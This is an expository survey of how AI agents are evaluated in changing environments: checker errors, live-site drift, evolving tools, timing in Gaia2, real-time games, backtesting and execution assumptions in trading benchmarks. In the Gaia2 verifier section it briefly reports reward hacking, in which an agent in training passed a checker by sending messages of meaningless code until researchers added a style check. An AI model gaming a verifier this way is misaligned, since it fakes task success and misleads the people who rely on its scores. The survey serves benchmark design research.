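In one *WebArena* run, the agent correctly listed five book recommendations from a forum but was still marked as failing. One *OSWorld* task asked for the battery percentage of a virtual machine that had no battery. The overall error rate has a 95% confidence interval of 10.4% to 22.0%, and the samples for single benchmarks are too small to rank them. If checkers elsewhere wrongly fail agents at the same rate (16 in 150), an agent that fails half its tasks has a true success rate about 5 percentage points above its score. This could be an overestimate, because Dong and colleagues reviewed only failures and so could not count runs that were wrongly passed.

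People who correct these errors need strict rules, or they may count doubtful cases as successes. *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (2026) changes a failure to a success only when the evidence clearly shows that the agent met the task's requirements. The agent's own claim is not enough. *Surfer 2* corrected 71 of *WebArena*'s tasks, or about 9%. Two groups that report a *WebArena* score may therefore have marked their agents against different answers.

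Some checkers are also random, because they are language models. *WebArena* uses GPT-4 to check whether an answer such as "2h58min" means the same as "2 hours 58 minutes". GPT-4's judgments matched those of Zhou and colleagues on 39 of 40 examples.

### Live websites and replicas

All five broken tasks in the AssistantBench sample failed because of the live web. In one, the agent was looking for a place to eat when the search engine DuckDuckGo returned an error. It switched to Google, which showed it a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep programs out. Zhu and colleagues note that Online-Mind2Web, which also uses live sites, exposes agents to pages whose content and layout keep changing. The agent doesn't cause these changes, and an answer that testers stored in March may be wrong by June.

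Changes on the internet can still affect a task that runs in a container if the agent can download things. Every Docker image in Terminal-Bench (2026) had fixed contents, but nine tasks still needed repair because something outside the image had changed. Tools that run on third-party servers are even less reliable. *MCPEvol-Bench* reports weekly tests of remote tool servers over three months, during which the share that worked fell from 72.7% to 52.0%.

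One remedy is to build a replica. REAL (Zhu and colleagues) recreates eleven real websites from deterministic snapshots, so every agent sees the same pages. A script checks changes to the site, and a language model grades open-ended answers. *TimeWarp* (2026) tests web agents on versions of websites from different periods, so testers can study the effect of a redesign without waiting for one. Fixed rules check 229 of its 231 goals, and their verdicts matched those of a GPT-5.1 judge 99.87% of the time, though both could still be wrong about the same answer. A replica does not change along with the real site, so somebody has to keep updating it if it is to stay realistic.

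### Changing a controlled environment on purpose

Four recent benchmarks keep the environment under the tester's control but revise it deliberately. In three of them, the revisions come between runs.

Li and colleagues' ProEvolve represents an online shop as a graph. The nodes are pieces of data, such as an order number, and the links are tools that lead from one piece to another. A language model proposes changes to the graph, and the system turns them into working code. The changes first add a capability, such as payment in installments, then add shortcuts between existing data, and finally remove tools. Fifty such sequences of four versions give 200 shops with 3,000 tasks, and a smaller airline set has 20 versions and 300 tasks.

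GPT-5 completed 56% of the steps in the original shop's tasks, 77% after the system added shortcuts and 45% after it removed tools. With tools removed, GPT-5 made an average of 20.6 tool calls per task, up from 8.1, partly because it kept retrying tools that no longer worked. Four of the five models did worse in this version than in the original shop. Because each version has its own tasks, some of these differences may come from the tasks rather than the tools, though Li and colleagues attribute them to the changes.

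*MCPEvol-Bench* avoids this problem by keeping its 201 tasks the same while a language model rewrites the code of 123 tool servers. The rewrites include eleven kinds of change, such as adding a tool or rewording its description. Twelve models attempt the tasks on the original servers, again after three rounds of changes, and again after five. Another language model grades the results from 1 to 10. GPT-5.4 fell from 7.23 to 6.24, a drop of 13.7%, while Claude Opus 4.6 fell only from 7.15 to 6.77. Adding tools lowered scores the most, while removing them had little effect.

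In one task, the agent has to find morning trains from Beijing to Shanghai. The agent originally asked for all trains between the two cities. After the ticket tool's description was revised to mention that another tool provided station codes, the agent looked up the codes, searched between just one station in each city and missed the other trains.

The researchers also tried 50 real, older versions of the servers, on which GPT-5.4 scored 12.3% lower than on the current ones. They take this as confirmation that evolving tools cause problems for agents. But the real servers changed from the older versions to the current ones, so the real changes raised scores on these tasks. A likelier explanation is that the tasks suit the version they were written for, and that any other version, older or newer, suits them less well.

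*EvoArena* arranges its changes in chains. Its terminal section turns 89 Terminal-Bench tasks into 441 versions that keep the same goal but change file locations, commands or permissions. A model solves a chain only if it solves every version in it. GPT-5.5 solved 62.8% of the versions but only 31.8% of the chains. Eight models averaged 43.6% of the versions and 21.5% of the chains.

Much of this gap might have appeared without any changes. DeepSWE-preview's success rate also fell from 34.4% to 15.5% when it had to solve an unchanged task in all five attempts. Separating the effect of change from that of repetition would require chains of identical versions as a control.

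The software section of *EvoArena* has 50 chains of 5 to 15 successive updates, taken from the histories of 12 repositories. After the agent attempts an update, the tester replaces its patch with the developers' own, so every agent starts the next task from the same code, regardless of how it did on the last one. The repository therefore evolves independently of the agent between tasks, but only the agent changes it during a task.

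The fourth benchmark, *AdaExploreBench* (Wang, Lai and colleagues, 2026), introduces a change within a run. It gives an agent a series of cases, for example in healthcare or finance, and four possible actions that range from weak to strong. A hidden rule determines the best action from some of the numbers that describe each case. The agent can invent cases to test how well each action would do. Partway through the run, the rule changes without announcement, so that one of the numbers it used is replaced by another and the effect of a third is reversed.

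Eight models each played 256 such episodes. On a scale where random choices average 0 and perfect ones score 100, Gemini 3.8 Flash did best with 67.3, followed by GPT-6 Sol with 61.9. Leaving out the change raised scores by an average of 6.2 points. Letting the agents keep earlier cases and choices in view raised them by 9.4, so gathering evidence seems to have been at least as hard as coping with the change. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash experimented more than Gemini, trying an average of 113 invented cases to Gemini's 88, but scored only 52.9 and was worse at identifying what had changed.

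The rule in *AdaExploreBench* changes independently of the agent. But the next batch of cases arrives only when the agent requests it, so the agent can take as long as it needs to think.

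## Environments that change while the agent is thinking

In one *Gaia2* task, the agent has to message the colleagues the user is meeting today and ask who is ordering the cab. If nobody answers within three minutes, the agent should order one itself. The simulated phone's clock keeps running while the agent thinks. *Gaia2* accepts a timed action up to 5 seconds early or 25 seconds late, so the agent has to order the cab between 2 minutes 55 seconds and 3 minutes 25 seconds after sending the messages. If it checks for replies at three minutes and then thinks for 40 seconds, it fails because the order is too late, even if the order is otherwise correct.

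An environment with a simulated calendar is asynchronous only if the calendar keeps running while the agent thinks. In Vending-Bench, a simulated vending machine business, the date advances only when the agent acts, so *ARE* classifies the benchmark as synchronous.

Suppose the agent observes state sₜ and thinks for k steps before taking action a. If the environment waits, the action takes effect in sₜ. If it doesn't, the action takes effect in sₜ₊ₖ, which the agent has not seen, and the next state follows with probability

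T(sₜ₊ₖ₊₁ | sₜ₊ₖ, a).

The agent therefore chooses k as well as a, explicitly or implicitly. Thinking longer usually improves the choice of a, but that choice is then based on an older observation.

### The simulated phone

*Gaia2* runs on Agents Research Environments (ARE), a simulator from Meta. Its simulated phone has twelve apps, including email, chats, a calendar and cabs, with 101 commands between them. The phone has ten versions, each built around an invented owner, such as a retired French physics professor. Each version contains at least 400,000 tokens of content, and a language model wrote most of it.

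Everything that happens on the phone is an event, whether the agent, the user or the simulator causes it. Testers schedule events at fixed times or relative to other events, and arrange them in a *directed acyclic graph*, a diagram whose arrows never form a loop. An event can happen only after all the events whose arrows point to it.

In one example, the user wants the family's streaming password. The agent asks the user's mother for it in the chat app and reports that it has done so. The user then tells the agent to forward the password to their father as soon as it arrives. While the agent is searching the chats, the simulator delivers the mother's reply by email. The agent receives a notification about the email and forwards the password.

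Notifications wait in a queue, and the scaffold adds them to the model's input at the start of each step. If an email arrives while the model is still reasoning, the model doesn't learn about it until it has finished. By default the agent is notified of new emails, messages and calendar changes, but it has to check for minor events such as new products in the shop. An agent with nothing to do can call a "wait" command, which makes the simulator skip to the next event, so a task that spans hours can run in minutes.

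ARE checks the result by comparing the agent's write actions with a list that human annotators prepared. The agent must use each write command the right number of times. Details such as the identity of an email must match exactly, while a language model judges whether free text has the right meaning. The actions must also come in an allowed order and, if the task sets a time, within the allowed window.

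Froger and colleagues compared this verifier with human labels on 450 runs and found that it matched 98% of them. A language model that judged each whole run by itself, using the same criteria, matched only 72%, and nearly half of the runs it passed were failures.

The check is stricter than the comparison of final databases in *τ-bench*. An agent fails if it puts an appointment on the wrong day and then moves it to the right one, because it has made an extra change. It also fails if it sends the right message through the wrong messaging app. During training experiments, an agent learned to get past an early version of the verifier by sending messages full of meaningless code, which the language model wrongly passed. The researchers added a check on the style of messages to stop this.

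### What happens when thinking takes time

*Gaia2* has 800 original tasks, 160 in each of five categories, and 320 modified ones that add noise or replace apps with other agents. Tasks in the Time category last at most five minutes. Froger and colleagues ran this category in two modes. In the default mode, the simulated clock advances by the time the model takes to respond. In the "instant" mode, every action takes one simulated second.

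| Model | Overall score | Time tasks, thinking counted | Time tasks, one second per action |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | 42.1% | 0.0% | 34.4% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 34.8% | 8.1% | 26.7% |

When thinking time was counted, GPT-5 at "high", the setting that makes it reason the longest, failed all 480 of its runs on the Time tasks. When thinking time was excluded, GPT-5 did better than Claude, so counting it reversed their order.

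GPT-5 also did worse on the Time tasks when its reasoning setting was raised from minimal to low, with its score falling from 5.2% to 2.3%. On ordinary tasks that require a series of actions, however, its score rose with more reasoning, from 31.9% at the minimal setting to 69.2% at the high one.

GPT-5 (high) still had the best overall score because Time is only one of seven equally weighted categories. Raising its Time score from 0.0% to 34.4% would have increased its overall score to only 47.0%. The overall ranking therefore doesn't show that the leading agent failed at tasks like ordering a cab on time.

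The published margin of error for the 0.0% success rate is ±0.0 only because the standard error formula gives zero whenever the observed rate is zero. An agent that succeeds 0.6% of the time has about a 1 in 20 chance of failing 480 independent runs in a row.

The scaffold may be part of the problem, because it allows only one command at a time and some tasks require several almost at once. Froger and colleagues tried a scaffold that issues commands in parallel. GPT-5 (low) finished Time tasks 207 seconds sooner on average, but its score fell from 2.3% to 1.0%, while Claude's rose from 8.1% to 9.5%. Both score changes are small enough to be due to chance. Froger and colleagues conclude that the main limit is the model's ability to reason and plan, but their results in instant mode suggest that slowness matters at least as much.

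### Later models

Meta's *Gaia2 Leaderboard* is of little use for newer models. In a copy from June 2026, the latest entry was from September 2025, and GPT-5 (high) still ranked first.

More recently, in *SCLATE*, Jung, Salekin and colleagues (2026) ran the 800 original tasks with five models in each of three scaffolds. The best combination, Claude Sonnet 5 in the Claude Code scaffold, passed 62.8%. GPT-5 (high) averaged 48.2% across the same five categories. The highest score on the Time tasks was 34.4%, which happens to be what GPT-5 (high) scored when its thinking took no time. Newer agents can thus do about as well with the clock running, though the scaffolds differ.

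Dividing the work among several agents can make timing worse. In *Proactive Agentic Orchestration*, Feng, Li and colleagues (2026) tested systems in which a main agent delegates parts of a task to others. With Gemini 3 Flash, a single agent passed 25.0% of the Time tasks, while five existing systems that delegate passed between 0.0% and 18.8%. In many such systems, the main agent can't revise its instructions until the other agent has finished or hit an error. Feng and colleagues let the other agents stop at any point and ask for new instructions, which raised the pass rate to 37.5%. But the sample had only 32 Time tasks, so the gain over the single agent was four tasks.

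### Games that measure time in tokens

A simulated phone makes it hard to vary time pressure without also changing the task. Games make this easier, because testers can speed up the same game. *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* introduces Real-Time Reasoning Gym, which has three games. In Freeway the agent crosses a road full of cars, in Snake it eats apples that soon disappear, and in Overcooked it makes soup with a scripted partner. Each game advances after the model has generated a fixed number of tokens, from 32,000 at the slowest setting to 4,000 at the fastest. If the agent has not chosen an action by then, the game applies a default, such as continuing in the same direction.

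The study compares three kinds of agent. A *reactive* agent uses DeepSeek-V3, which answers without long reasoning, to choose one action per step. A *planning* agent uses the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 to plan several moves, and may spend many steps planning. The third, AgileThinker, runs both models in parallel. R1 keeps planning while the steps pass. Near the end of each step, V3 reads the latest state and R1's unfinished reasoning, then chooses a move.

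Scores run from 0 to 1 and are averages over the three games. With 8,000 tokens per step, the reactive agent's score fell from 0.89 to 0.15 as the games went from easy to hard, while AgileThinker's fell only from 0.88 to 0.50. At medium difficulty, cutting the time per step from 32,000 tokens to 4,000 lowered the planning agent's score from 0.92 to 0.05 and AgileThinker's from 0.90 to 0.58. In one game of Snake, the reactive agent went for the nearest apple and trapped itself three moves later. The planning agent saw the trap, but it was still analysing the first position after the snake had moved on.

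AgileThinker's advantage comes partly from the fact that the clock measures elapsed time rather than the amount of computing, so running a second model alongside the first adds no measured time.

Schneider and colleagues tried to teach a single model when to stop thinking. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small reasoning model, on Frogger and Snake. During training, the games kept running, new observations entered the model's input while it was reasoning, and the games gradually sped up.

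They compared it with two other versions of the same model. One had trained on games that paused until it moved. The other had a fixed token budget for each move and had to act when the budget ran out. The table shows the results on a version of Frogger that none of them had trained on, in which the frog must cross the road and come back. Each row covers 2,048 games.

| Training | Tokens per game step | Won | Lost by a wrong move | Lost by not moving in time |
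|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game waits | 400 | 49.2% | 0.0% | 50.8% |
| Game waits | 50 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Fixed budget per move | 400 | 97.2% | 2.8% | 0.0% |
| Fixed budget per move | 50 | 24.2% | 75.8% | 0.0% |
| Schneider and colleagues' method | 400 | 94.6% | 2.0% | 3.4% |
| Schneider and colleagues' method | 50 | 69.3% | 11.7% | 19.0% |

Separating losses caused by a wrong move from losses that happen while the agent is still thinking shows why an agent failed, which a success rate alone does not. At 50 tokens per step, the model trained on games that wait for the agent never lost by a wrong move. That doesn't show it chose moves well, because an agent has little chance to make a wrong move if a car hits its frog while the agent is still thinking.

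In Snake, the researchers added the three parts of the training one at a time. At 50 tokens per step, on the kinds of game used in training, the average reward rose from 0.02 to 0.55 when the game ran during training, to 0.60 with observations during reasoning, and to 0.85 with the gradual increase in speed. At 200 tokens per step, adding the observations had a much larger effect, raising the reward from 0.56 to 0.94. This suggests that scaffolds like the one in *Gaia2*, which withhold new information until the model has finished a step, may put agents at a disadvantage. Special training may not be necessary, since *LLMs are General Asynchronous Agents* (2026) describes a way for existing models to take in new text and images while reasoning.

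Schneider and colleagues tested only one small model on simple games, so their results provide little evidence about larger models. "Real-time" also refers to very different speeds in the two game studies. At DeepSeek's measured rate of about 0.047 seconds per token, a step of 8,000 tokens lasts more than six minutes, while a step of 50 tokens lasts 2.4 seconds.

### The model or the servers

Suppose model A generates 2,000 tokens at 100 tokens per second before ordering the cab, and model B generates 1,000 tokens at 25 per second. Model A takes 20 seconds and model B takes 40. If both start thinking at the three-minute mark, only A meets the 25-second limit. If the test measured time in tokens instead, B would count as twice as fast as A.

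| Clock | What counts as time | What it ignores | What it compares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wall clock | Everything, including queues, outages and rate limits | Nothing | The complete service a user gets |
| *Gaia2*'s default | How long the model takes to respond | Time lost to repeated server errors | Models on their providers' working servers |
| *Gaia2*'s instant mode | One second per action | How long the agent thinks | The quality and number of actions |
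| Tokens | The length of the output | How long each token takes | How economically agents think |

Measuring an agent's speed in wall-clock time reflects the delay a user experiences, whatever its cause, but it makes results hard to repeat. When Meta's researchers tried it, scores fell, largely because of providers' rate limits. *ARE* omits these results because they can't be reproduced.

By default, *Gaia2* pauses the simulated clock while the model responds, then moves it forward by the time the response took. If the server fails and the tester has to try again, the lost time is not added to the clock. *ARE* justifies this by treating speed as an intrinsic property of the model and server failures as a separate problem.

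Speed is not really intrinsic to a model, however, because the same model runs faster on better hardware or a less busy server. A provider could therefore raise its *Gaia2* score by buying more chips. Jung and colleagues acknowledge that their scores partly reflect the speed of each scaffold and server.

Testers also differ on when slowness counts as failure. *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models* (2026), which uses *Gaia2* tasks for training, counts a run as a failure if the model stalls for 300 seconds.

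Measuring time in tokens keeps server speed from affecting the results. *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* reports that the number of tokens explained 99.86% of the variation in how long DeepSeek's models took. When the researchers repeated the games with a real clock and six-minute steps, AgileThinker still scored highest in all three. In Freeway, it scored 0.88, against 0.24 for the reactive agent and 0.12 for the planning agent.

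This supports using tokens to compare agents built on the same family of models, the only use the study recommends. The study warns that comparing different models may be unfair because they divide text into tokens differently. A large model may also take much longer to generate each token than a small one. The token clock also ignores the time a model takes to read its input. That is reasonable when the output is long, but less so for an agent that reads a long email history and then issues a short command.

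None of these clocks is right for every purpose. *Gaia2*'s most informative result is the pair of scores with and without thinking time. The gap between them, 34.4 percentage points for GPT-5 (high) and 18.6 for Claude 4 Sonnet, is roughly how much each model's slowness lowered its score on 2025 servers.

When several agents share an environment, one agent's speed can affect another's score. In the shooting games of *ROAR* (2026), the game and each player run separately, so none of them waits for the others. An agent on a slow server may be an easier target, and its opponents may look more skilful than they are.

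### Scripted events

Scheduled messages arrive at the same time in every run, so testers can give every agent the same events even though the environment keeps changing while the agent thinks. ARE is deterministic given the same starting state, random seed and agent actions, including their timing.

The agent's timing is harder to repeat. A response that takes 8 seconds in one run may take 15 in the next, so a message could arrive before the agent's decision in one run and after it in the other. This variation adds to the randomness of the language model's output. A token clock removes the timing variation because the same output always takes the same amount of simulated time.

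Jung and colleagues compared *Gaia2*'s original simulator with two versions of their own. They ran the same agent seven times on each of 50 tasks in all three simulators, for a total of 1,050 runs. Every scheduled event arrived in the right order and within 2 seconds of its scheduled time. Although the events were repeatable, the agent sometimes got different results in two runs of the same task, and this happened about as often within one simulator as between their simulator and the original.

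Scripting also makes the environment less realistic. The annotators write a friend's reply before the agent has written to the friend, so a rude message and a polite one get the same reply. If a task has several turns, ARE normally starts the next turn only if the agent has done everything right so far. This saves computing time, but the agent never has to deal with the consequences of an earlier mistake. Instructions such as "after exactly 3 minutes" are also more precise than most people's requests.

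Some events in *Gaia2* follow from the agent's own actions. This is true of every change that matters in the Adaptability category, while the Time category mixes such events with ones that occur independently of the agent.

Scripting makes immediate scoring possible because the annotators know what will happen and can work out the right response in advance. They can't do this when the right response depends on tomorrow's share prices.

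## Running every agent on the same sequence of events

Tuesday's recorded prices are enough to calculate the result of every portfolio an agent could have chosen on Monday, and to identify the best one, which nobody knew at the time. In the earlier example, an agent with $10,000 put 60% into a share that rose from $100 to $102, and gained $120. Each percentage point bought one share, so the agent would have gained $200 with all its money in shares, $100 with half and nothing with none.

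In a *replay*, or backtest, testers reuse a record of past events to evaluate other agents. For example, they can show a new model last month's prices one day at a time, let it trade, and compare its return with that of an agent that traded live that month.

### The argument for replay

The argument has three premises:

1. The agent's actions do not affect the recorded sequence.
2. The tester knows the rules that determine the endogenous part and the score.
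3. The record contains everything the agent might ask to see.

If all three are true, the tester can calculate what any agent would have earned on that sequence. Sinclair and colleagues put this in symbols. Let ξₜ be the exogenous information that arrives at step t, such as the next prices, and let sₜ be the endogenous part e together with everything that arrived earlier. After action aₜ, the endogenous part becomes

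eₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, aₜ, ξₜ),

and the agent receives the reward r(sₜ, aₜ, ξₜ). A tester who knows f and r and has recorded ξ₁, ξ₂ and so on can work through the steps with any agent's actions. The result is exact for that sequence, but one sequence is only one sample of how a market can behave.

Many records of past decisions are less useful than a record of prices, because they show only the result of the choice that was made. *Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2010) tests programs that recommend news on Yahoo's front page. The site's log shows whether a reader clicked the article displayed, but not whether the reader would have clicked a different one. The method therefore keeps only the visits where the program being tested picks the article that the reader saw. If the site chose at random among 20 articles,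 that leaves about one visit in 20. A record of prices has no such gaps, because a share's price on Tuesday is the same whatever the agent bought on Monday.

Baek, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents for Inventory Control*, built a test that meets all three premises by design. The agent orders stock for a shop. Each of the 1,320 test cases fixes in advance how many units customers will want in every period and how long every order will take to arrive. If the shop has Iₜ units, receives Aₜ and faces demand dₜ, it carries over

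Iₜ₊₁ = max(0, Iₜ + Aₜ − dₜ).

The agent is told the full demand afterwards, even when the shop has sold out. A score of 1 means the shop sold to every customer and never had stock left over. A standard ordering formula averaged 0.445, and Gemini 3 Flash alone averaged 0.494. When the model was given the formula's recommendation and could override it, the average rose to 0.538.

### Comparing agents with perfect hindsight

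A complete record also lets testers calculate which sequence of actions a₁, a₂, … would maximise the total reward if all of ξ were known in advance. Sinclair and colleagues call this the hindsight-optimal solution. No real agent can be expected to match it, since it uses information that arrives too late for the agent to act on. The sailor from the earlier example averages 26.5 by always taking route 2, but would average 0.49 × 1 + 0.51 × 50 = 25.99 with advance knowledge of the wind.

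The gap is small there, but it can be large in a market. Suppose a share rises or falls by 2% each day with equal probability. No trader can expect to gain by buying it. A trader who knew each day's result in advance would hold the share only on days when it rose, and would gain an average of 1% a day, or about 64% over 50 days. An agent's shortfall from that figure mostly reflects how volatile the share was.

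Baek and colleagues' score has a milder version of this problem. *SabreAgent* (2026) notes that in the same test cases, an agent with perfect knowledge of demand can score 1 when orders arrive immediately. In a third of the cases, however, orders take four periods to arrive. The shop starts empty, so in these cases it has nothing to sell until the fifth period. If such a case lasted 20 periods with equal demand in each, even an agent with perfect foresight could not score above 0.8.

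Still, a ceiling that no agent can reach is useful if agents come close to it. Sinclair and colleagues tested ways of assigning customers' programs to machines in a cloud computing centre. A planner with perfect hindsight needed on average 4.96 fewer active machines than a common rule of thumb. Their method, *hindsight learning*, needed 4.33 fewer, so it achieved at least 87% of the possible saving. Three standard reinforcement learning methods did worse than the rule of thumb.

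Hindsight learning scores an action on each recorded sequence by adding its immediate reward to the most that an agent with perfect foresight could earn afterwards. It then averages each action's scores over the sequences and selects the action with the highest average. The sailor has only one decision to make, so the averages are the true ones and the method selects route 2. A sailor who instead copied the best action from each recorded sequence would choose route 1 on 51% of trips.

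When more decisions follow, hindsight learning can overrate actions that depend on a lucky guess later. Suppose an agent can take $3 today or guess a coin toss tomorrow and win $5 if it is right. The guess has an expected value of $2.50. An agent with perfect foresight would always win the $5, so hindsight learning rates the guess above the $3, even though it earns 50 cents less on average.

Sinclair and colleagues measure this problem with the *hindsight bias*. Let Q* be an action's true value, Q† its value with perfect foresight afterwards, a* the truly best action and a† the one that looks best with foresight. The bias is

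[Q†(a†) − Q*(a†)] − [Q†(a*) − Q*(a*)],

or (5 − 2.50) − (3 − 3) = $2.50 for the coin toss. Only the difference between the two overestimates matters, so the method works well if foresight inflates every action's value equally. They prove that the total loss is never more than the expected bias added up over all steps. In some packing problems the loss stays constant however long the task lasts, but in other problems it grows in proportion to the number of steps.

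### Why shared days make comparisons more precise

Let a and b be the amounts by which two agents' returns on the same day differ from their own averages. Since (a − b)² = a² + b² − 2ab, averaging over days gives

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B).

If two agents' returns each have variance σ² and have correlation ρ, the variance of the difference between them is 2σ²(1 − ρ). Returns from separate trading windows are uncorrelated, so the variance is 2σ². If the agents share a window and their returns have a correlation of 0.9, it falls to 0.2σ². The variance of an average is inversely proportional to the number of days, so comparing the agents with the same precision takes only a tenth as many days in a shared window.

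For example, suppose that two agents' daily returns each have a standard deviation of 1% and a correlation of 0.9 on shared days, and that one agent earns an average of 0.1 percentage points more per day. The daily difference between their returns then has a variance of 0.2 squared percentage points. If days are independent, the expected difference reaches 1.96 standard errors after 1.96² × 0.2 / 0.1² ≈ 77 shared days. In separate windows, each agent would have to trade for about 768 days, or three years.

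Miller calls this reduction in variance "free" when two models answer the same questions, and gives an example where it lowers the variance by a third. If the two models' scores have equal variances, that corresponds to a correlation of one third between them. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) points out that perfect correlation can reduce the variance to zero. Baek and colleagues report a margin of about ±0.018 for each ordering method separately. This probably overstates the uncertainty about the differences between methods, because a case hard for one is likely to be hard for all.

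Pairing can also make a comparison less precise, when the same events help one agent and hurt the other. Sinclair and colleagues recommend pairing for the sailor because the wind usually affects both routes alike, but in their table an east wind makes route 1 slow and route 2 fast. The correlation between the average times is −1, so comparing the routes on the same trips doubles the variance of the difference, relative to using separate trips. Something similar would happen with two traders if one bet on a share rising and the other on it falling. Pairing also doesn't remove the randomness in each model's own output, which testers have to measure by repeating runs.

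In *Look Back*, Kim, Abbasov and colleagues (2026) use the same cancellation to train agents when nobody knows the environment's rules. They give the example of a planet where the chaotic movements of three suns make the weather impossible to predict. Someone there who has just lived through a heatwave can still judge whether sheltering a day earlier would have helped. Similarly, they train a model to take an observed sequence and predict how it would have gone if the agent had acted differently. They then subtract the predicted result from the real one, and prove that under certain conditions this reduces the noise without biasing the training.

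### When the environment reacts

In the earlier marketplace example, a rival always charges 5% less than the agent. When the agent sells mugs for $10, the record shows the rival charging $9.50. If testers replay the record to an agent that charges $9, the new agent appears to undercut its rival by 50 cents, but the real rival would have charged $8.55.

Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, analyse this mistake as a game. In each round the player makes a move xₜ and suffers a loss between 0 and 1. An *oblivious* opponent sets losses that depend only on the current move, while an *adaptive* opponent can react to all the earlier ones, so the loss is fₜ(x₁, …, xₜ). The usual definition of regret compares the player's total loss with that of an alternative move y, calculated as

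Σ fₜ(x₁, …, xₜ₋₁, y).

Here the opponent reacts to the player's real history while the player secretly plays y, which is what happened with the mugs. *Policy regret* instead uses

Σ fₜ(y, y, …, y),

the loss if the player had really played y from the beginning. The two are equal for an oblivious opponent. For an adaptive one, *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) finds no natural interpretation of the usual definition.

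Policy regret and the usual regret can differ by as much as the player's whole score. For example, an opponent might impose a loss of 1 in every later round if the player's first move is "left", and no loss otherwise. Over 100 rounds, a player who chooses the first move by tossing a coin expects to lose 49.5, while one who always plays "right" loses nothing, so the policy regret is 49.5. The usual regret is zero because, whatever the first move was, "left" and "right" lead to the same loss in each later round.

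Arora and colleagues use this example to prove that no algorithm can guarantee policy regret that grows more slowly than the number of rounds. The player can do better if the opponent remembers only the last few moves. By repeating each move many times, the player mostly sees how the opponent reacts to that move. This guarantees policy regret that grows no faster than T^(2/3) over T rounds, compared with √T for ordinary regret. Over a million rounds, ignoring constants, these bounds are 10,000 and 1,000.

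In markets, the reaction begins with the *order book*, the list of prices at which people offer to buy and sell. *How to Evaluate Trading Strategies* (Balch, Mahfouz and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which the cheapest offers are 200 shares at $585.94, 200 at $585.98, 200 at $586.10 and 300 at $586.89. An agent that buys 900 shares takes all of them and pays $325 more than if every share cost $585.94. The purchase removes those offers from the book, but the rest of the record comes from a day when they were still there.

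Balch and colleagues replayed an hour of recorded orders and inserted purchases twice the size of the best offer. On average, the price jumped and then drifted back towards the recorded price. They also simulated a market with 100 simple computer traders whose orders depended partly on current prices. They ran each simulation twice with the same random numbers, once with a large order and once without. In this market, the price settled at a new level after the large order.

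The order in the artificial market took every offer within 1% of the best price, so the two experiments used orders of different sizes. It is also uncertain which result is more realistic, because nobody can observe a real market on the same day both with and without an order.

Even a small participant can affect the data it records, as video streaming shows. A video player downloads a film in short pieces and chooses the picture quality of each. Engineers often test new players by replaying download speeds recorded in old sessions. But a connection takes time to reach full speed, so a player that requests small, low-quality pieces may record lower speeds than one that requests large pieces over the same connection.

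Alomar, Hamadanian and colleagues (2022), in *CausalSim*, adjusted one such player and compared it with a rival. Ordinary replay predicted that the adjusted player would stall 1.34 times as much as the rival, but when they deployed it to real viewers, it stalled only 0.7 times as much. Their method had predicted an improvement. It treats the connection's capacity, rather than the observed speed, as exogenous, and estimates that capacity from sessions in which viewers received a player at random.

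A shop can likewise affect its future demand. In one version of the *gym-invmgmt* simulator (Barati and Hu, 2026), average demand falls by 10% whenever the shop runs out of stock and recovers by 1% in each period when it doesn't. Recovering from one shortage takes 11 periods. Replaying demand recorded at a well-stocked shop would therefore overstate the performance of an agent that often runs out. Barati and Hu can calculate the best possible plan when demand is fixed, but with this feedback demand depends on the plan, so their perfect-foresight benchmark may no longer be optimal.

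### When orders don't go through as assumed

Even if an agent's trades are too small to move prices, the tester still needs the right rules for updating the agent's portfolio. In the equations in *LiveTradeBench*, every order goes through in full at the observed price and without fees. Xue (2026), in *How Execution Assumptions Change Short-Horizon Sharpe Rankings*, tested whether such assumptions affect which agent wins.

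Xue ran twelve trading policies, five of them based on language models, on the same computer-generated prices. Each policy made 12 decisions on each of ten price paths in three kinds of market. Xue repeated this under six sets of execution rules. The most generous set filled every order completely and at once. The "default" rules delayed orders by one step, limited their size and made the agent pay more for larger ones.

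Xue compared the rankings with *Kendall's tau*, which is 1 if two rankings are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. In a calm market with two assets, tau between the rankings under the generous and default rules was 0.82, so about 60 of the 66 pairs of policies stayed in the same order. In a volatile market, tau was only 0.21, and about 40 pairs stayed in the same order. All five language model policies rose in the ranking, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro went from ninth place to second.

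These figures are uncertain. The 95% intervals run from 0.48 to 0.94 for the calm market and from 0.00 to 0.52 for the volatile one, so they overlap. Many of the policies also had similar scores, so small changes could reorder them. With ten assets instead of two, and one policy fewer, tau in the volatile market rose from 0.24 to 0.85. The ranking by total return was also steadier than the ranking by Sharpe ratio, with a tau of 0.70 in the volatile market. The Sharpe ratio depends on a standard deviation, which can change a lot when it is calculated from only 12 returns and a delay alters one or two of them. Xue's results therefore suggest that rankings from short tests with few assets can be unreliable, but they don't show that language models trade better under realistic rules.

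A policy's own costs and the share of its orders that went through explained less than 2% of the variation in how far it moved in the ranking, so running the test once and subtracting the costs later is not enough. Xue therefore recommends rerunning every policy under at least one other plausible set of rules.

*AlphaOpsBench* (2026) raises the related problem that subtracting fees afterwards works only if the fees would not have changed later trades. Suppose an agent spends its last $100 on contracts that cost 50 cents each. Without fees it can buy 200, but with a fee of 1.75 cents per contract it can afford only 193, and its next decision starts from a different portfolio.

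Language models may also decide differently once their portfolios differ. Xue took the decisions that nine policies had made under the generous rules, replayed them under the default rules, and got a tau of 0.56. When the policies made new decisions under the default rules, tau was 0.44, although some of that difference may come from randomness in the models' output.

*PredictionMarketBench* (Arora and Malpani, 2026) replays much more detailed records from Kalshi, a US exchange for contracts that pay $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. Four episodes from January 2026 contain about 379,000 snapshots of order books, 297,000 trades and the final outcomes. An agent can accept an existing offer immediately, or it can name its own price, join a queue and pay a quarter of the fee. If 500 contracts are already waiting at 40 cents, an agent that wants 20 at that price has to wait until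 recorded trades have filled those 500.

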